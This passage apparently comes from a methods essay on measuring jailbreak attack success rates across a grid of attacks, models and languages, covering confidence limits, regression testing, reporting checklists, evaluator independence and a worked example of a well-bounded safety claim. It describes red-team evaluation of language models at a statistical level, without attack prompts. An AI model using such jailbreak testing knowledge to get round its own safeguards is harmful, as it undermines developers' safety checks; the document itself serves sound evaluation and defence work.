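Suppose a company will not release a model if any cell in the grid might have an ASR above 20%. With 50 runs per cell, every clean cell (one with no successes) passes, because its upper confidence limit is 17% even after correcting for 480 cells. A cell with one success has a corrected limit of about 21%, so it needs more runs before the company can decide. If the threshold were 5%, the evaluator would know before starting that 24,000 runs could not clear even the clean cells of a mixed grid. The company could add runs, test fewer cells or delay the release.

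Limited claims are also enough for regression tests, which check whether a new version of a model is worse than the last one or whether a fix has worked. The evaluator runs the same cells before and after the change, and these cells don't have to represent any others because the comparison is only about them. If a cell had an ASR of 30% and no attack succeeds in 100 fresh runs after a fix, its ASR is now below 3% with 95% confidence. The fresh runs should use new requests, because developers may have fixed only the exact prompts in the test. Gray Swan similarly keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

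Other people can also check a precise claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. "Every clean cell has an ASR below 17%" is such a claim, since another evaluator could refute it by rerunning the cells. However, Cotra is mainly concerned with the risk of losing control of AI systems, and she considers it hard to set confident limits on that risk even a few months ahead. A limit on jailbreaks in a known grid does not solve that problem.

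### What to report

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, covers statistical analysis, the sharing of data and the wording of claims. As the Princeton comment describes it, the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as averages, and warns that the statistics may not account for factors such as prompt format. The comment asks for more, including the variation between repeated runs and the effect of rewording prompts. It also recommends against presenting a single run as proof of reliable performance. Adapted to a sparse red-team grid, these recommendations suggest that a report should include:

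- the estimand, with the success criterion, the number of attempts and the weights on the cells
- every factor and level in the full grid, and how many cells ran, did not run or could not run
- how the evaluator chose the cells, with the sampling probabilities if the choice was random
- the number of runs and successes in each cell, and for each request where possible
- the judge's error rates, and the languages, attacks and models on which people checked them
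- an interval for each main result, stating which factors it treats as fixed and how many comparisons it allows for
- the highest ASR in any tested cell, and the upper limit for cells with no successes
- predictions for untested cells, in a separate table from the measurements
- the conditions that the test left out, such as retries, scaffolds and other languages
- the test dates, the model versions, who paid, and any ties between the evaluator and the developers

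The Princeton comment also supports publishing transcripts, because readers can find failures in them that the scores don't show. Transcripts of successful jailbreaks may contain dangerous instructions, so an evaluator may have to restrict them to trusted reviewers.

The evaluator should also say which choices they made before seeing the results. Gringras registered the main scaffold study in advance, including a 2-point margin within which two configurations would count as equivalent. This mattered because other choices would have changed the conclusions. For example, scoring refusals by keywords instead of with a language model would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

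Evaluators need to describe their ties to developers, not just state that they are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of conditions for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access to future models. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, according to Faisal, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Ties can also be technical. Gringras discloses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, was also the main model used to build the test software.

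Here is a weak claim of a common kind, about an invented test on the constructed grid:

> We tested jailbreaks across 480 combinations of attack, model and language. Only 2% succeeded, so the models are safe in all eight languages.

Suppose the evaluator had in fact run 240 of the 480 cells, chosen at random, with 100 different requests in each. That uses all 24,000 runs. The highest count in any cell was 14 successes in 100. A cell with an ASR of 30% would almost never produce so few, so the evaluator can treat all 240 cells as free of weaknesses that large and use the limit of four from the earlier table. The results would support this version:

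> We ran 240 of 480 cells, chosen at random, in December 2026. Each cell had 100 different requests, with one attempt per request at the models' default settings. On average, 2.0% of attempts produced a fully compliant response. The 95% interval for the average over all 480 cells is 0.9% to 3.1%, accounting for the choice of cells and requests. The highest count in any tested cell was 14 successes in 100, for encoding in Thai on model Y. We found no cell with an attack success rate of 30% or more, but up to four of the 240 untested cells could have a rate that high (95% confidence). The judge agreed with human readers on 190 of 200 sampled responses, and we did not correct the rates for its errors. We did not test repeated attempts, other languages or attacks outside the 12 listed.
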